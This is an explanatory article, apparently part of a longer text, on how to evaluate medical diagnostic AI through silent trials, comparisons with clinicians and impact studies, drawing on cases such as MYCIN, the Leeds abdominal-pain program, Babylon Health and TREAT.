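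The main cause of the model's poor performance in the trial was the file format. The original images were compressed JPEGs, whereas the new ones were PNGs. When the team converted the new images to JPEG, the area under the curve rose to about 0.85. The infants in the trial were also younger, and the balance between left and right kidneys had changed, but adding each child's age and the side of the kidney to the model's inputs barely helped. Differences in how data are recorded or stored could also make a diagnosis network fail, for example if one hospital records temperature in Fahrenheit or its software stores a missing test as zero.

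Before a silent trial begins, the researchers freeze both the network, as for any external validation, and the software that converts hospital data into findings. Campanella and colleagues' program for running silent trials in pathology labels each result with the model version that produced it, so results from different versions cannot get mixed up.

The researchers then register the analysis by publishing their plan before they see any results. The plan specifies the main diseases, the decision threshold, the number of patients, and how to count blanks and failures. It should also state which results would be good enough to proceed. For example, the network might have to detect at least 90% of embolisms even at the lower end of the confidence interval. Without such a rule, researchers can persuade themselves afterwards that a disappointing score is acceptable. *Clinical predictive artificial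 intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) lists the current reporting guidelines. One of them, STARD-AI (2025), covers studies of diagnostic accuracy and requires a clear description of the system and its version.

The plan must also specify what to do if the network gives a high probability of embolism to a patient the doctors are about to send home. Nobody yet knows whether such warnings are reliable, and acting on them would change the care that the trial is supposed to leave unchanged. One compromise is for a doctor outside the treating team to review these cases soon afterwards. An ethics committee should approve the arrangement before the first patient enrols.

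During the trial, someone has to enter the findings without changing the patient's care. If the treating doctor fills in a long form, it may remind them to order a test they would otherwise have forgotten. Kwong and colleagues avoided this by having a separate research team run the model. But researchers with plenty of time may enter data more carefully than busy doctors will later, so ordinary staff should also enter the findings on some shifts.

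The researchers log every failure as well as every prediction. Campanella and colleagues note that a system may not identify an eligible patient, may lack the data it needs, may crash, or may deliver its answer too late. Suppose 50 of 1,000 eligible patients have an embolism, and the network gives a timely answer for 880 patients, including 44 with an embolism. If it detects 42 of those 44, its sensitivity is 95% among patients with a timely answer. Counting the other six patients with an embolism as misses lowers it to 84%, which is closer to what a hospital would experience.

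Once the patients' final diagnoses are established, clinicians review each dangerous miss, such as an embolism to which the network gave a probability below 2%. The cause might be a typing error, a blank that the software treated as "absent", a disease missing from the network or a wrong probability within it. Each needs a different fix, and an average score would not distinguish them.

The researchers also check whether accuracy differs between groups of patients. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* treats such checks as an ethics requirement at this stage and adds stress tests with deliberately difficult inputs. The groups are often too small for firm conclusions. Kwong and colleagues' final model detected all six obstructed kidneys in girls, but with so few cases, the true miss rate could be as high as 39%, as with the six fictitious cases.

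Finally, the researchers decide whether to stop, repair the network or proceed. A repaired network is a new version and must be tested on new patients. After their repairs, Kwong and colleagues retrained the model with data from the first silent trial, then tested it in a second silent trial on 711 kidney images from 202 infants. The area under the curve was 0.92. At the threshold they chose, the model detected 99% of the obstructed kidneys but also raised a false alarm for almost half of the unobstructed ones. The 99% is less certain than it looks, because the 75 images of obstructed kidneys came from only 28 infants.

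*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British silent trial in which the hidden results helped the team choose the system's settings and write its safety documents in preparation for use.

Many silent trials are less thorough. Campanella and colleagues cite a review that found 75 silent trials in 16 countries. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Lana Tikhomirov, who worked on a review of such trials, says some trials reported measures that weren't clinically useful, while others covered "the bareminimum" and gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. There are no formal guidelines yet, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, another review, found that researchers don't use the same terms for these trials. Adelaide University's researchers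 are working on guidance and want silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt an AI tool.

A good result in a silent trial would justify showing clinicians the network's output in a further study, but not yet relying on it in routine care. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that a silent trial cannot directly show whether a system saves time. Such a trial also cannot show whether the network would improve doctors' decisions, because none of them has seen its output.

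## How should the network be compared with clinicians?

A silent trial also lets researchers compare the network with clinicians, because both judge the same patients without seeing each other's answers. The network's scores mean little without this comparison. A network that detects 80% of embolisms could help a great deal in a hospital where doctors detect 60%, but much less in one where they detect 95%.

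### Agreeing with experts and being right

Many evaluations measure how often a network agrees with clinicians, but this can favor a less accurate network. Suppose an expert makes a yes-or-no diagnosis for 100 patients and gets 80 right. Network A reproduces the expert's reasoning perfectly, so it gives the same 100 diagnoses, including the 20 wrong ones. Network B corrects 15 of the expert's mistakes and makes five new ones. It is right about 90 patients but agrees with the expert about only 80, so it scores lower than Network A on agreement. When the experts approved the cardiopulmonary network's answers on the six fictitious cases, they likewise confirmed only that its reasoning was similar to theirs.

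Pathfinder, a network that diagnoses more than 60 diseases of the lymph nodes from what a pathologist sees under the microscope, had a more elaborate test with the same limitation. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) compared two versions of the network. The first treated all findings as independent once the disease was known, and the second had arrows between related findings. A pathologist who had recently trained under Nathwani entered what she saw in 53 cases. Nathwani, who had supplied the network's probabilities, then read her findings and rated from 0 to 10 how well each version's answer matched his own beliefs. He did not know which version he was rating. The first version averaged 7.99 and the second 8.94.

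One point on such a scale is hard to interpret, so they also measured the harm that each version's errors would cause. Nathwani estimated how bad it would be to have one disease and receive a diagnosis of another. His unit was the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death. Two weeks of unnecessary antibiotics might cost a patient about five micromorts, while mistaking Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, for mononucleosis is often fatal. The loss in each case was:

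loss = expected harm from the network's diagnosis − expected harm from the expert's diagnosis

The average loss was 340 micromorts for the first version and 16 for the second, about a twentyfold difference in harm. Counting disagreements with Nathwani would have hidden this difference, because the first version chose the same diagnosis in 47 of the 53 cases and the second in 50. But 53 cases are too few to measure the difference well. The published spread of the losses implies that one case accounted for nearly half of the first version's total loss, or more.

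Heckerman and Nathwani conclude that the second version was at least as accurate as the expert, Nathwani himself. However, they calculated harm using his own probabilities, so the harm from his diagnoses was zero by definition, and any mistake he shared with the network counted as correct. They found no statistically significant difference between the two, but with only three disagreements, the test had little chance of detecting one. Nathwani also worked from a list of findings, not from the slides he would normally examine.

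They did not use the patient's true disease as the standard because, in an earlier study, pathologists who were not specialists misread so many features that their errors hid the difference between the two versions. Removing those errors makes sense when comparing two sets of probabilities. But a comparison with clinicians has to include both kinds of error, because a misread slide can harm a patient as much as a wrong probability.

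When a medical question has no single right answer, expert opinion may be the best standard available. MYCIN, a Stanford University program that recommended antibiotics, used rules instead of a probabilistic network. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, gave it written summaries of ten difficult meningitis cases. Seven Stanford physicians and a medical student prescribed for the same cases, with no time limit and access to any textbook. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions, along with the treatment each patient had actually received. The specialists did not know who had written each prescription or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

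The specialists found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five Stanford faculty members, 57.5% for the actual treatment and 30% for the student. Without these comparisons, MYCIN's score would have looked poor. MYCIN received only two more acceptable ratings than the best faculty member (52 and 50 out of 80), so the study does not show that it was better than a good specialist.

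The specialists also disagreed with each other. For one patient, four of the eight specialists chose penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, but the other four added a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. Yu and colleagues therefore added a check that did not depend on opinion. They looked at whether each treatment would have worked against the microbe that laboratories later identified. MYCIN's treatment passed in all ten cases, and the student's failed in three.

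### The Leeds trial of 1971

The Leeds team tested its program for acute abdominal pain more realistically. Over 11 months of 1971, it studied 304 emergency patients at one surgical unit, essentially every eligible patient except repeat admissions and three others. The program received the findings that the registrar, a surgeon in training, had recorded on first seeing the patient. The team withheld the program's diagnosis from the surgeons until they had made their own and treated the patient.

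| Who made the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| House surgeon (the most junior doctor) | 72.2% |
| Registrar | 77.0% |
| Most senior clinician to see the patient | 79.6% |
| Program | 91.8% |

The closest comparison is between the program and the registrar, because they used the same findings. The senior clinician often saw the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer, and so had an advantage. The team also counted the program's failures strictly. Its 25 errors include eight cases in which the patient's condition was not on its list, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst, and two in which the doctors could not agree on the findings.

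The kinds of error matter as well as the total. Of 85 patients with appendicitis, the program recognised 84 and the senior clinicians 75. The program wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in six patients whose pain had no identifiable cause, and the clinicians did so in 27. The team estimated that following the program's diagnoses would have led to six unnecessary operations and no delay in treating appendicitis. The surgeons performed more than 20 unnecessary operations and kept six patients with appendicitis under observation for over eight hours. Since the program did better on both measures, the comparison favours it regardless of how one weighs an unnecessary operation against a delay.

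Hasman notes that the choice of illness gave the study a usable reference standard, because surgeons can often see the cause of the pain when they operate. But 149 of the 304 patients were finally diagnosed with "non-specific abdominal pain", which for most of them meant that the pain had settled and nobody had found a cause. The surgeons also decided whom to operate on, so they influenced which diagnoses got checked. If a mild case of appendicitis had cleared up without surgery, the study would have recorded it as non-specific pain and marked a correct diagnosis of appendicitis as wrong.

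The result also came from the program's home hospital. In the later Scottish study, the clinicians were more accurate than the program at all three hospitals.

### Long lists and short lists

A system that suggests ten diagnoses is more likely to include the right one than a doctor who writes down two. Fraser, Long and Naimi (2003) faced this problem in *Evaluation of a Cardiac Diagnostic Program in a Typical Clinical Setting*, which tested the Heart Disease Program, a causal network with much the same scope as the cardiopulmonary network. Six physicians at a Boston teaching hospital entered findings for their own patients and recorded their diagnoses before they could see the program's. Fraser later established the final diagnoses of 114 patients from their charts.

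The program detected 53% of the final diagnoses and the physicians 35%. But the program listed about 11 diagnoses per patient, and only 25% of its suggestions were correct, compared with 56% of the physicians'. When the researchers varied the length of the program's list to draw an ROC curve, the area under it was 0.70, compared with 0.68 for the physicians. The program was therefore hardly better than the physicians at distinguishing correct diagnoses from incorrect ones, and its higher detection rate came mostly from making more suggestions.

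The physicians' results also depended on what the researchers asked for. For the first group of patients, the physicians listed an average of two diagnoses and named 19% of each patient's final diagnoses. For the second group, the researchers asked for fuller lists, and the physicians' average rose to four diagnoses and their share to 54%. The program's share rose from 53% to 60%. Better data entry probably contributed to the improvement. A paper on the first group alone would have reported that the program named almost three times as many of the final diagnoses as the physicians.

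This study is otherwise a good template for testing the cardiopulmonary network, because the program's intended users entered real patients during their ordinary work. Its main weaknesses are the small number of physicians, who chose the patients themselves, and the reference standard. The charts came from the patients' own doctors, and the person who reviewed them had helped develop the program. A new study could use independent reviewers and have the clinicians and the network each give the same number of diagnoses, or make a decision such as whether to order a scan.

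Experts' lists can be incomplete too. In *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994), ten expert clinicians summarized 105 difficult cases based on real patients. The four commercial programs tested, Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, scored between 52% and 71% for correct diagnoses. On average, they suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses the experts had listed as reasonable. But each program suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but later judged relevant. A score based only on the original lists would have counted these suggestions as errors.

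Kassirer gave the programs a C in *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (1994), an editorial in the same issue of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They might have done better on routine patients. The experts who supplied the lists had also written the cases, so we can't tell from the study how an ordinary doctor would have done on the same summaries.

### Which errors count more?

In Leeds the program made fewer errors of both kinds, but often, between the network and the clinicians, one misses fewer cases and the other raises fewer false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 emergency patients have an embolism. The doctors detect 42 of them and order scans for 100 patients who don't have one. The network detects 46, but its results lead to scans for 180 patients who don't have one. The doctors are more accurate overall, at 89% compared with the network's 82%.

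The network finds four more embolisms but leads to 80 more unnecessary scans. With a decision threshold of 5%, finding one embolism is worth 19 unnecessary scans, so finding four is worth 76, slightly fewer than the 80 extra scans. With a threshold of 2%, finding four is worth 196 scans, and the network is clearly better. Because the comparison depends on the threshold, researchers should fix it in their registered plan.

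The plan should also define "as good as doctors", usually by setting a margin. For example, the margin might allow the network's sensitivity for embolism to be up to five percentage points lower than the doctors'. The network would then pass only if the whole confidence interval for the difference (network minus doctors) is above −5 points.

Suppose that, of the 50 embolisms, the network and the doctors both detect 40, the network alone detects six, the doctors alone detect two, and both miss two. The network's detection rate is eight percentage points higher, but with so few patients the 95% confidence interval runs roughly from three points lower to 19 points higher. This shows that the network is not much worse than the doctors at finding embolisms, but not that it is better. Researchers need both results for each patient to calculate this interval, which is one reason to test the network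 and the doctors on the same patients.

### Babylon's claim to match doctors

In summer 2018, the British company Babylon Health announced that its system could diagnose "on-par with human doctors" (*Babylon Health says AI abilities ‘on par with human doctors’*, Digital Health News, 2018). The system was a Bayesian network for general practice. Medical experts had drawn its graph and estimated how often each disease causes each symptom.

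*A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018) compared the Babylon system with seven general practitioners (GPs). Independent doctors wrote 100 vignettes, and other GPs acted as the patients. The system and the seven GPs questioned these patients and listed possible diagnoses. The table shows how often their lists included the intended disease, and what share of the listed diseases were the intended one. The F1 score combines these two measures. The last row is calculated from the published scores of the other six doctors.

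| | Included the intended disease | Share of listed diseases that were correct | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babylon | 80.0% | 44.4% | 57.1% |
| Average of seven doctors | 83.9% | 43.6% | 57.0% |
| Average without Doctor B | 87.3% | 44.7% | 58.7% |

Six of the seven doctors included the intended disease more often than Babylon did, even though the first two rows of the table are nearly equal. The exception, Doctor B, scored only 64.1%. Enrico Coiera, a professor of medical informatics, pointed out in *Paper Review* (2018) that removing Doctor B puts the humans ahead on every measure in the table. Babylon replied that all the doctors were registered and regularly saw real patients, and that even without Doctor B its system performed about as well as Doctors A and D. That is a reasonable defence of keeping Doctor B in the average, but a result that depends on one of seven doctors is too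 fragile to establish parity. Babylon's 80 successes in 100 vignettes are also compatible with a true rate from 71% to 87%.

Babylon answered all 100 vignettes and each doctor answered between 47 and 78, so they did not face the same set of cases. Every vignette described a disease that the network covered, and the doctors had to choose their diagnoses from the network's list. Razzaki and colleagues explain that this restriction kept the judges from recognising which answers came from the computer. They acknowledge that it may have helped the doctors find the intended disease, while preventing them from giving a fuller answer.

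Coiera also notes that some of the GPs who played patients worked for Babylon and might have described symptoms in ways that suited its system. He compares the whole test to scoring a system on the data used to develop it, which goes too far because Razzaki and colleagues state that they kept the test vignettes completely separate from those used in development.

A senior doctor who did not know the source of each list of diagnoses rated 83% of Babylon's as acceptable or better, compared with an average of 90% for the doctors. This judge had helped write the vignettes. Two GPs employed by Babylon were harsher on the system, rating 52% and 53% of its lists acceptable, compared with 84% and 71% of the doctors'. Babylon was more cautious than the doctors about how urgently patients needed care. The first judge considered 97% of its advice urgent enough to be safe, compared with 93% of the doctors',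 but 7% of it was overcautious, compared with about 3% of theirs.

Babylon also publicised a score of 81% on questions from the exam that British GPs take at the end of their training. The average pass mark was 72%. In the paper, the system put the correct disease among its top three suggestions in 13 of 15 questions from one part of the exam (87%) and 27 of 36 from another (75%). The 81% appears to be the average of these two percentages. Counting each question equally gives 40 out of 51, or 78%. A candidate who must choose one answer would get no credit for a second or third guess. Pulse reported that the Royal College of General Practitioners called the comparison "dubious" because Babylon had used revision questions that did not necessarily represent the real exam. Razzaki and colleagues write that the result does not show an ability to pass the full exam.

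In November 2018, *The Lancet* published a letter, *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers* (Fraser, Coiera and Wong, 2018). Hamish Fraser, its first author, had also tested the Heart Disease Program. According to Digital Health News' *Review says Babylon’s AI claims lack ‘convincing evidence’* (2018), Fraser and his colleagues commended Babylon for describing its system in some detail. But they found no convincing evidence that the system could outperform doctors in any realistic situation, and warned that it "might perform significantly worse". One reason was that doctors, rather than the lay people who would use the product, had entered the data.

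Babylon answered that the study was a pilot, that it had never meant to claim superiority in natural settings, and that a larger real-world study was under way. In a statement quoted in Postelnicu's *Researchers question Babylon claims that its system beat doctors at RCGP exam*, the company said its chatbot had matched doctors "on specific primary care cases under test conditions". This claim is much closer to the evidence than the original announcement.

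Babylon's next study changed how the network ranked diseases. In *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* (2020), Richens, Lee and Johri argue that the most probable disease is not always the best explanation of a patient's symptoms. An elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue may well have emphysema, but angina is a better explanation of those symptoms. Their method estimates how many of the symptoms would disappear if a doctor could cure one disease and change nothing else.

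Suppose the network gives this patient a 40% probability of emphysema and a 30% probability of angina (these figures are invented). If emphysema causes none of the symptoms, curing it would remove none, so it scores 0. If curing angina would remove an average of two symptoms in a patient who has it, angina scores 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and moves to the top of the list.

On 1,671 vignettes, the ordinary ranking was 72.5% accurate and the new ranking was 77.3% accurate. The 44 doctors in the study averaged 71.4%, and the new ranking did better than about three quarters of them. The comparison between the two rankings is convincing because both used the same network and vignettes. The new ranking placed the correct disease higher in 412 cases and lower in 31. The comparison with doctors, however, depends on invented patients. The new scores are not probabilities, so a doctor cannot compare them with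 a decision threshold. In the example, an angina score of 0.6 corresponds to a probability of only 30%.

The article originally declared no competing interests. An *Author Correction* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2021) changed this to say that all three authors were Babylon employees. It also made the code and data behind the results public, so outsiders can check the calculations.

Many people were already using the product by then, and Babylon said its symptom checker had been used more than 1.7 million times, according to Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot*. David Watkins, a doctor who tested the app and posted its mistakes on Twitter, complained that nobody had shown it to be clinically valid. Babylon's medical director conceded that the company had found 20 cases in which it could improve the service, the Dutch site SmartHealth reported, and the company acknowledged "genuine errors in our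 AI". A comparison on consecutive real patients could have measured how often ordinary users meet such errors, which cannot be estimated from cases that a critic selects.

Babylon collapsed in 2023, and two of its American subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy. Businesses fail for many reasons, so this is not evidence for or against the network's accuracy.

### General AI systems since 2025

General-purpose AI systems now do far better than these programs on published cases. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft tested a system on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It diagnosed up to 85.5% correctly, while physicians working without books, colleagues or internet searches averaged 20% on a sample of the cases. Journals choose such cases because they are unusual, and someone has already gathered the findings needed to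 solve them. The developers of INTERNIST-I, an early diagnostic program, tested it on cases from the same journal and warned against using such cases to validate a program for clinical use. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2025) came closer to practice by including real emergency patients in Boston. An OpenAI model diagnosed them more accurately than two experienced physicians, especially at triage, when little information was available. The model and the physicians all worked from notes that hospital staff had already written, so the study did not test whether the model could obtain the same information from a patient.

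## Do patients fare better when clinicians use it?

The system's answers didn't affect patients' care in any of these comparisons. In an impact study, researchers show clinicians the output and compare their decisions and their patients' outcomes with those of clinicians who don't see it.

The benefit can be much smaller than the network's accuracy suggests. Suppose 50 of 1,000 emergency patients have an embolism. The doctors alone would detect 40. The network alone would detect 45, made up of 37 of the doctors' 40 and eight of the ten they would miss. The doctors consult the network for 60% of patients, and when it disagrees with them, they change their minds half the time.

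- Embolisms gained: 8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 2.4
- Embolisms lost: 3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9

The network's lead of five embolisms shrinks to a gain of 1.5 when doctors use it. Most of the loss comes from doctors not consulting the network or not acting on its good advice (disuse), and 0.9 comes from doctors following its wrong advice (over-reliance). Some of the remaining patients would have recovered without treatment or been diagnosed when they came back the next day.

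Doctors may also enter findings differently from the researchers who tested the network, so it may give them worse answers. Data entry takes time, too. With many older diagnostic systems, it took more than 15 minutes per patient, or more than five hours in a shift with 20 patients.

A network that detects fewer cases than doctors do can still help if it catches some that they miss. Suppose the doctors detect 40 of the 50 embolisms and the network detects only 35, but those include six of the ten the doctors miss. Doctors who look again whenever it flags a possible embolism, and ignore its negative results, could find 46, though its false alarms would lead to extra scans. A system can help even when its answer is useless, because a doctor who has to enter twenty findings must first ask about them.

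### The system alone and the system with a user

The team behind ISABEL, a British program that suggests diagnoses for sick children, measured these two things separately. Unlike a probabilistic network, ISABEL compares a free-text description of the patient with descriptions of more than 5,000 diseases and lists ten suggestions, without ranking them by probability. In the first study, one of the developers entered 99 invented cases and 100 real patients, and the program's suggestions included the final diagnosis in 95% of them.

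Ramnarayan, Roberts and colleagues (2006), in *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, then recruited 76 paediatricians and medical students to try ISABEL on written cases based on real children. The participants recorded their diagnoses, tests and treatments, saw ISABEL's suggestions, and could then revise their answers. They included the most likely diagnosis in 67.5% of 751 attempts before seeing the suggestions and in 74.7% afterwards.

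The two studies used different cases, so the gap between 95% and 74.7% is only a rough measure of what was lost. If ISABEL performed as well on the second set of cases, it suggested the most likely diagnosis in about 232 of the 244 attempts where the participant had missed it, but participants added it in 54. Participants described the same case to the program in very different words, yet its suggestions hardly varied, so the main difficulty was probably recognising the right suggestion among ten.

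The program also did some harm. The average list of diagnoses grew from 3.9 to 5.7, and the average number of irrelevant diagnoses doubled from 0.7 to 1.4. Participants added 86 important tests after seeing the suggestions but deleted 64 others they had already planned, so counting only the additions would overstate the benefit to testing about fourfold.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* found a larger gap among its human volunteers. Andrew Bean and colleagues randomly assigned these 1,298 British adults to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition, meaning one that might explain the symptoms, came up at each stage.

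| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first drop came from incomplete data entry. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 participants left out important details in their first message, and only seven of them supplied more later. The second drop occurred after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. The chatbots suggested about two conditions per conversation. Of these suggestions, 34% were correct, compared with 39% of the conditions participants finally listed, so participants chose little better than they would have by picking from the suggestions at random.

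People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who used one. The participants were lay people role-playing, and the chatbots date from 2024, so the figures don't apply to a doctor with a current system. But the study also cites an experiment in which physicians with a language model did only slightly better than unaided physicians, and both did worse than the model alone.

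### The 1986 trial

The largest early impact study tested the Leeds program for acute abdominal pain. Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, followed 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors at eight British centres. They collected 4,075 cases in a baseline period before the computers arrived and 12,662 in a test period afterwards. One centre, Brighton, had no usable baseline.

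During the test period, junior doctors filled in a structured form for each patient. The computer used Bayes' rule to compare the findings with data on 6,000 patients from 13 countries. Unlike in the 1971 comparison, doctors could see the result before deciding what to do.

| Outcome | Before | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis was correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Surgical team's diagnosis was correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
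| Appendix had burst before surgery, among patients with appendicitis | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Operations that found nothing needing emergency surgery | 313 a year | 174 a year |
| Decisions that delayed necessary surgery by a day or endangered life | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The fall in deaths could easily be due to chance, since a difference at least this large would occur about a third of the time if the system had no effect on mortality (p = 0.34). Adams and colleagues put more weight on deaths linked to a bad decision, which fell from 0.17% to 0.04% (p = 0.04). These were only about seven deaths in the first period and five in the second, and deciding which deaths to count required judgment.

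The result for burst appendixes is stronger. Their number fell from about 28 to 15 per 1,000 patients with abdominal pain, and they also fell as a percentage of the appendixes removed. The percentage alone could have fallen even if just as many appendixes had burst, because surgeons might have removed more mildly inflamed ones.

The program's own diagnosis was correct in 68.2% of the 5,739 cases in which doctors used it and the final diagnosis was known. Including the cases that doctors had considered too obvious to enter raises the figure to just over 70%. The program was less accurate than the surgical teams were after investigation, but much more accurate than the first doctor was at baseline (45.6%), so an inexperienced doctor working at night had something to gain from it.

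Doctors used the system less than the plan required. They completed the form for 77% of patients. They ran the computer themselves in 44.5% of the cases where the plan called for it, and a research assistant ran it in about another 30%. Of the 76 doctors who answered a survey afterwards, 30% said it took too much time when they were busy. Use might therefore be much lower in a hospital without a research assistant.

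### The forms or the computer?

The doctors received the computer together with a form listing what to ask, and some also received regular reports on their own performance. To separate the effects, Adams and colleagues divided 112 doctors at four of the centres into groups that received different combinations of these. The first doctor's accuracy rose from 45.7% at baseline to 56.7% with forms alone, and to 64.8% with forms and a computer. Forms therefore accounted for 11 points of the gain and the computer for eight. In a statistical analysis, forms and computers both contributed significantly, and about equally.

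Part of the gain may have come from making doctors commit to a diagnosis. Adams and colleagues counted a missing diagnosis as an error, and the share of patients for whom the first doctor gave no diagnosis fell from 14% to 2%. At baseline, about 53% of the diagnoses given were correct. If the additional diagnoses had been equally accurate and the doctors' reasoning had not improved, overall accuracy would still have risen by about six percentage points, a third of the total improvement.

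The Leeds team had already found evidence that the program's advice was not essential. In 1974 it reported that the surgeons had improved during its earlier trial and that the gains faded after the trial ended. The team had withheld the program's diagnoses during treatment, so the improvement more likely came from better records, feedback and the surgeons knowing they were being checked than from the program's advice.

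Sutton (1989) took this view in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a review of fifteen years of such studies. He judged the program less accurate than clinicians and the studies badly flawed, but accepted that patient care had improved in hospitals that introduced the program. He attributed much of the improvement to structured data collection and some to feedback, and advised researchers to work on those instead of the computer.

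The 1986 figures support Sutton only in part. Forms produced more than half of the gain, but doctors with a computer did better. That extra gain is hard to interpret, because these doctors also got an immediate response to every case and more attention from the project. A cleaner test would give both groups the same form on the same screen and show the probabilities to only one group. The cardiopulmonary team would need this design too, because otherwise a hospital might buy a network for a benefit that a paper form could provide.

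Supporters of the program could cite Airedale, a district hospital in Yorkshire that had used it for twelve years, as evidence that doctors do not always lose interest once a trial ends. But many doctors elsewhere did lose interest. Seven health districts in north-west England introduced the system in 1987, and twelve months later only two still used it routinely (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993, *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*).

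### What a before-and-after study cannot exclude

Anything else that changed between the two periods could explain the improvement in 1986. Hospitals might have hired better junior doctors, gained quicker access to an operating theatre, or seen milder cases. Doctors may also work more carefully when they know someone is studying them (the Hawthorne effect).

Adams and colleagues could answer some of these objections. Patients' ages, diagnoses and arrival rates were similar in both periods. Accuracy rose at every hospital with a baseline, which unrelated local changes would be unlikely to cause, but a national improvement in surgical training would also have raised accuracy everywhere. At four centres, the team introduced the different aids at different times, which it believed corrected for the Hawthorne effect.

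The reference standard is also a problem, because a diagnosis counted as correct if it matched the one at discharge. If the first doctor records the computer's diagnosis of "non-specific abdominal pain", the surgeon may later copy it into the discharge letter, and the two diagnoses will agree whether or not they are right. Counting burst appendixes is less prone to this problem, because the surgeon sees them.

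### Comparing hospitals over the same period

Researchers can rule out most outside changes as the cause of any difference in outcomes by choosing at random who gets the system and following both groups over the same months. They usually randomise whole wards or doctors rather than patients, because a doctor who has learned something from the system with one patient can't unlearn it when treating the next.

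This is called cluster randomisation, and it requires more patients, because patients of the same ward tend to have similar results:

effective number of patients = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC)

Here *n* is the number of patients, *m* is the number in each ward, and the ICC (intraclass correlation) measures how alike patients in one ward are. With 1,000 patients in ten wards and an ICC of just 0.02, the trial provides as much information as one with 336 independent patients.

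TREAT, a system that helps doctors choose an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the germ, went through a randomized controlled trial. It uses a probabilistic network to estimate which bacteria are likely and which drugs would work against them. According to the summary in *Long-term survival in patients included in a randomized controlled trial of TREAT* (Leibovici, Kariv and Paul, 2013), the system significantly increased the share of patients whose first antibiotic was appropriate, shortened hospital stays and reduced the use of broad-spectrum drugs, which kill many kinds of bacteria and encourage resistance. The trial was too small to show whether fewer patients died within a month.

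This is some of the best evidence that a probabilistic network can improve care, though it concerns choosing a treatment rather than making a diagnosis. The benefit may vary by setting. *Evaluation of the decision support system for antimicrobial treatment, TREAT* (2014) found that, in a Danish acute ward, the system's advice could reduce the harm from resistance but covered fewer of the patients' infections than the hospital's own guidelines did.

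Two Israeli hospitals later installed TREAT for routine use. In *The impact of a decision support treatment for antibiotic decisions*, Leibovici, Paul and colleagues compared patients before and after the installation (1,735 before and 5,930 after at the larger hospital). Appropriate treatment improved by 24% to 51%, and the death rate fell by 12%. Meanwhile, doctors used the system less and less, until use was "almost nil" and the hospitals discontinued it.

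If few doctors were consulting TREAT for much of the second period, something else may have produced part of the improvement. The researchers still believe in the system and blame its low use on how it fitted into doctors' work. They recommend letting doctors enter data and prescribe in one place, get help with doses, and receive an answer almost at once.

### The Intermountain pneumonia tool

A stepped-wedge trial introduces a system at one group of hospitals after another until all of them have it. During the rollout, researchers can compare hospitals that have the system with those still waiting for it, which helps separate its effect from a general trend. Dean, Vines and colleagues (2022) used this design to test ePNa, a pneumonia tool built into the electronic records of Intermountain Healthcare, an American hospital group. They introduced it at 16 community hospitals between December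 2017 and June 2019.

Among 6,848 emergency patients with pneumonia, 30-day mortality fell from 8.6% before the tool to 4.8% after it, Physician's Weekly reports. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the odds of death were 38% lower (odds ratio 0.62, 95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.79). A review, *AI-based clinical decision support systems for antibiotic therapy in common adult infections* (2026), reports that the share of patients who received guideline-recommended antibiotics rose from 83.5% to 90.2%, and that the first dose came eight minutes sooner. It also reports that doctors treated 46.9% of patients without admitting them, up from 29.2%, while the share admitted within the following week rose only from 5.2% to 6.1%.

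Changes of this size seem too small to prevent so many deaths. Doctors used ePNa for 67% of eligible patients. If it helped only those patients, it must have more than halved their risk of death to produce the overall result. Nathan Dean, who led the trial, told Medical Xpress (*Electronic pneumonia decision support helps reduce mortality by 38% in community hospitals*, 2022) that decisions become more consistent with best practice even when doctors reject a recommendation. That is plausible, but AJMC's *Study finds electronic clinical decision support tool improves mortality* notes that the researchers could not separately analyse the patients whose doctors had used the tool.

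Differences between the earlier and later patients may explain some of the fall. The raw figures imply an odds ratio of about 0.54, and adjustment moved it to 0.62, which suggests that the later patients were less ill. The study also excluded patients who were admitted with pneumonia but discharged with a different diagnosis. If the tool changed which patients doctors diagnosed with pneumonia, the before and after groups are not quite comparable, and adjustment can correct only for recorded differences.

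It is unclear whether the version of ePNa in the trial used a Bayesian network to recognise pneumonia. Even if it did, the tool also graded severity and advised on tests, antibiotics and where to treat the patient. The trial tested these functions together, so it can't show how much the diagnosis contributed.

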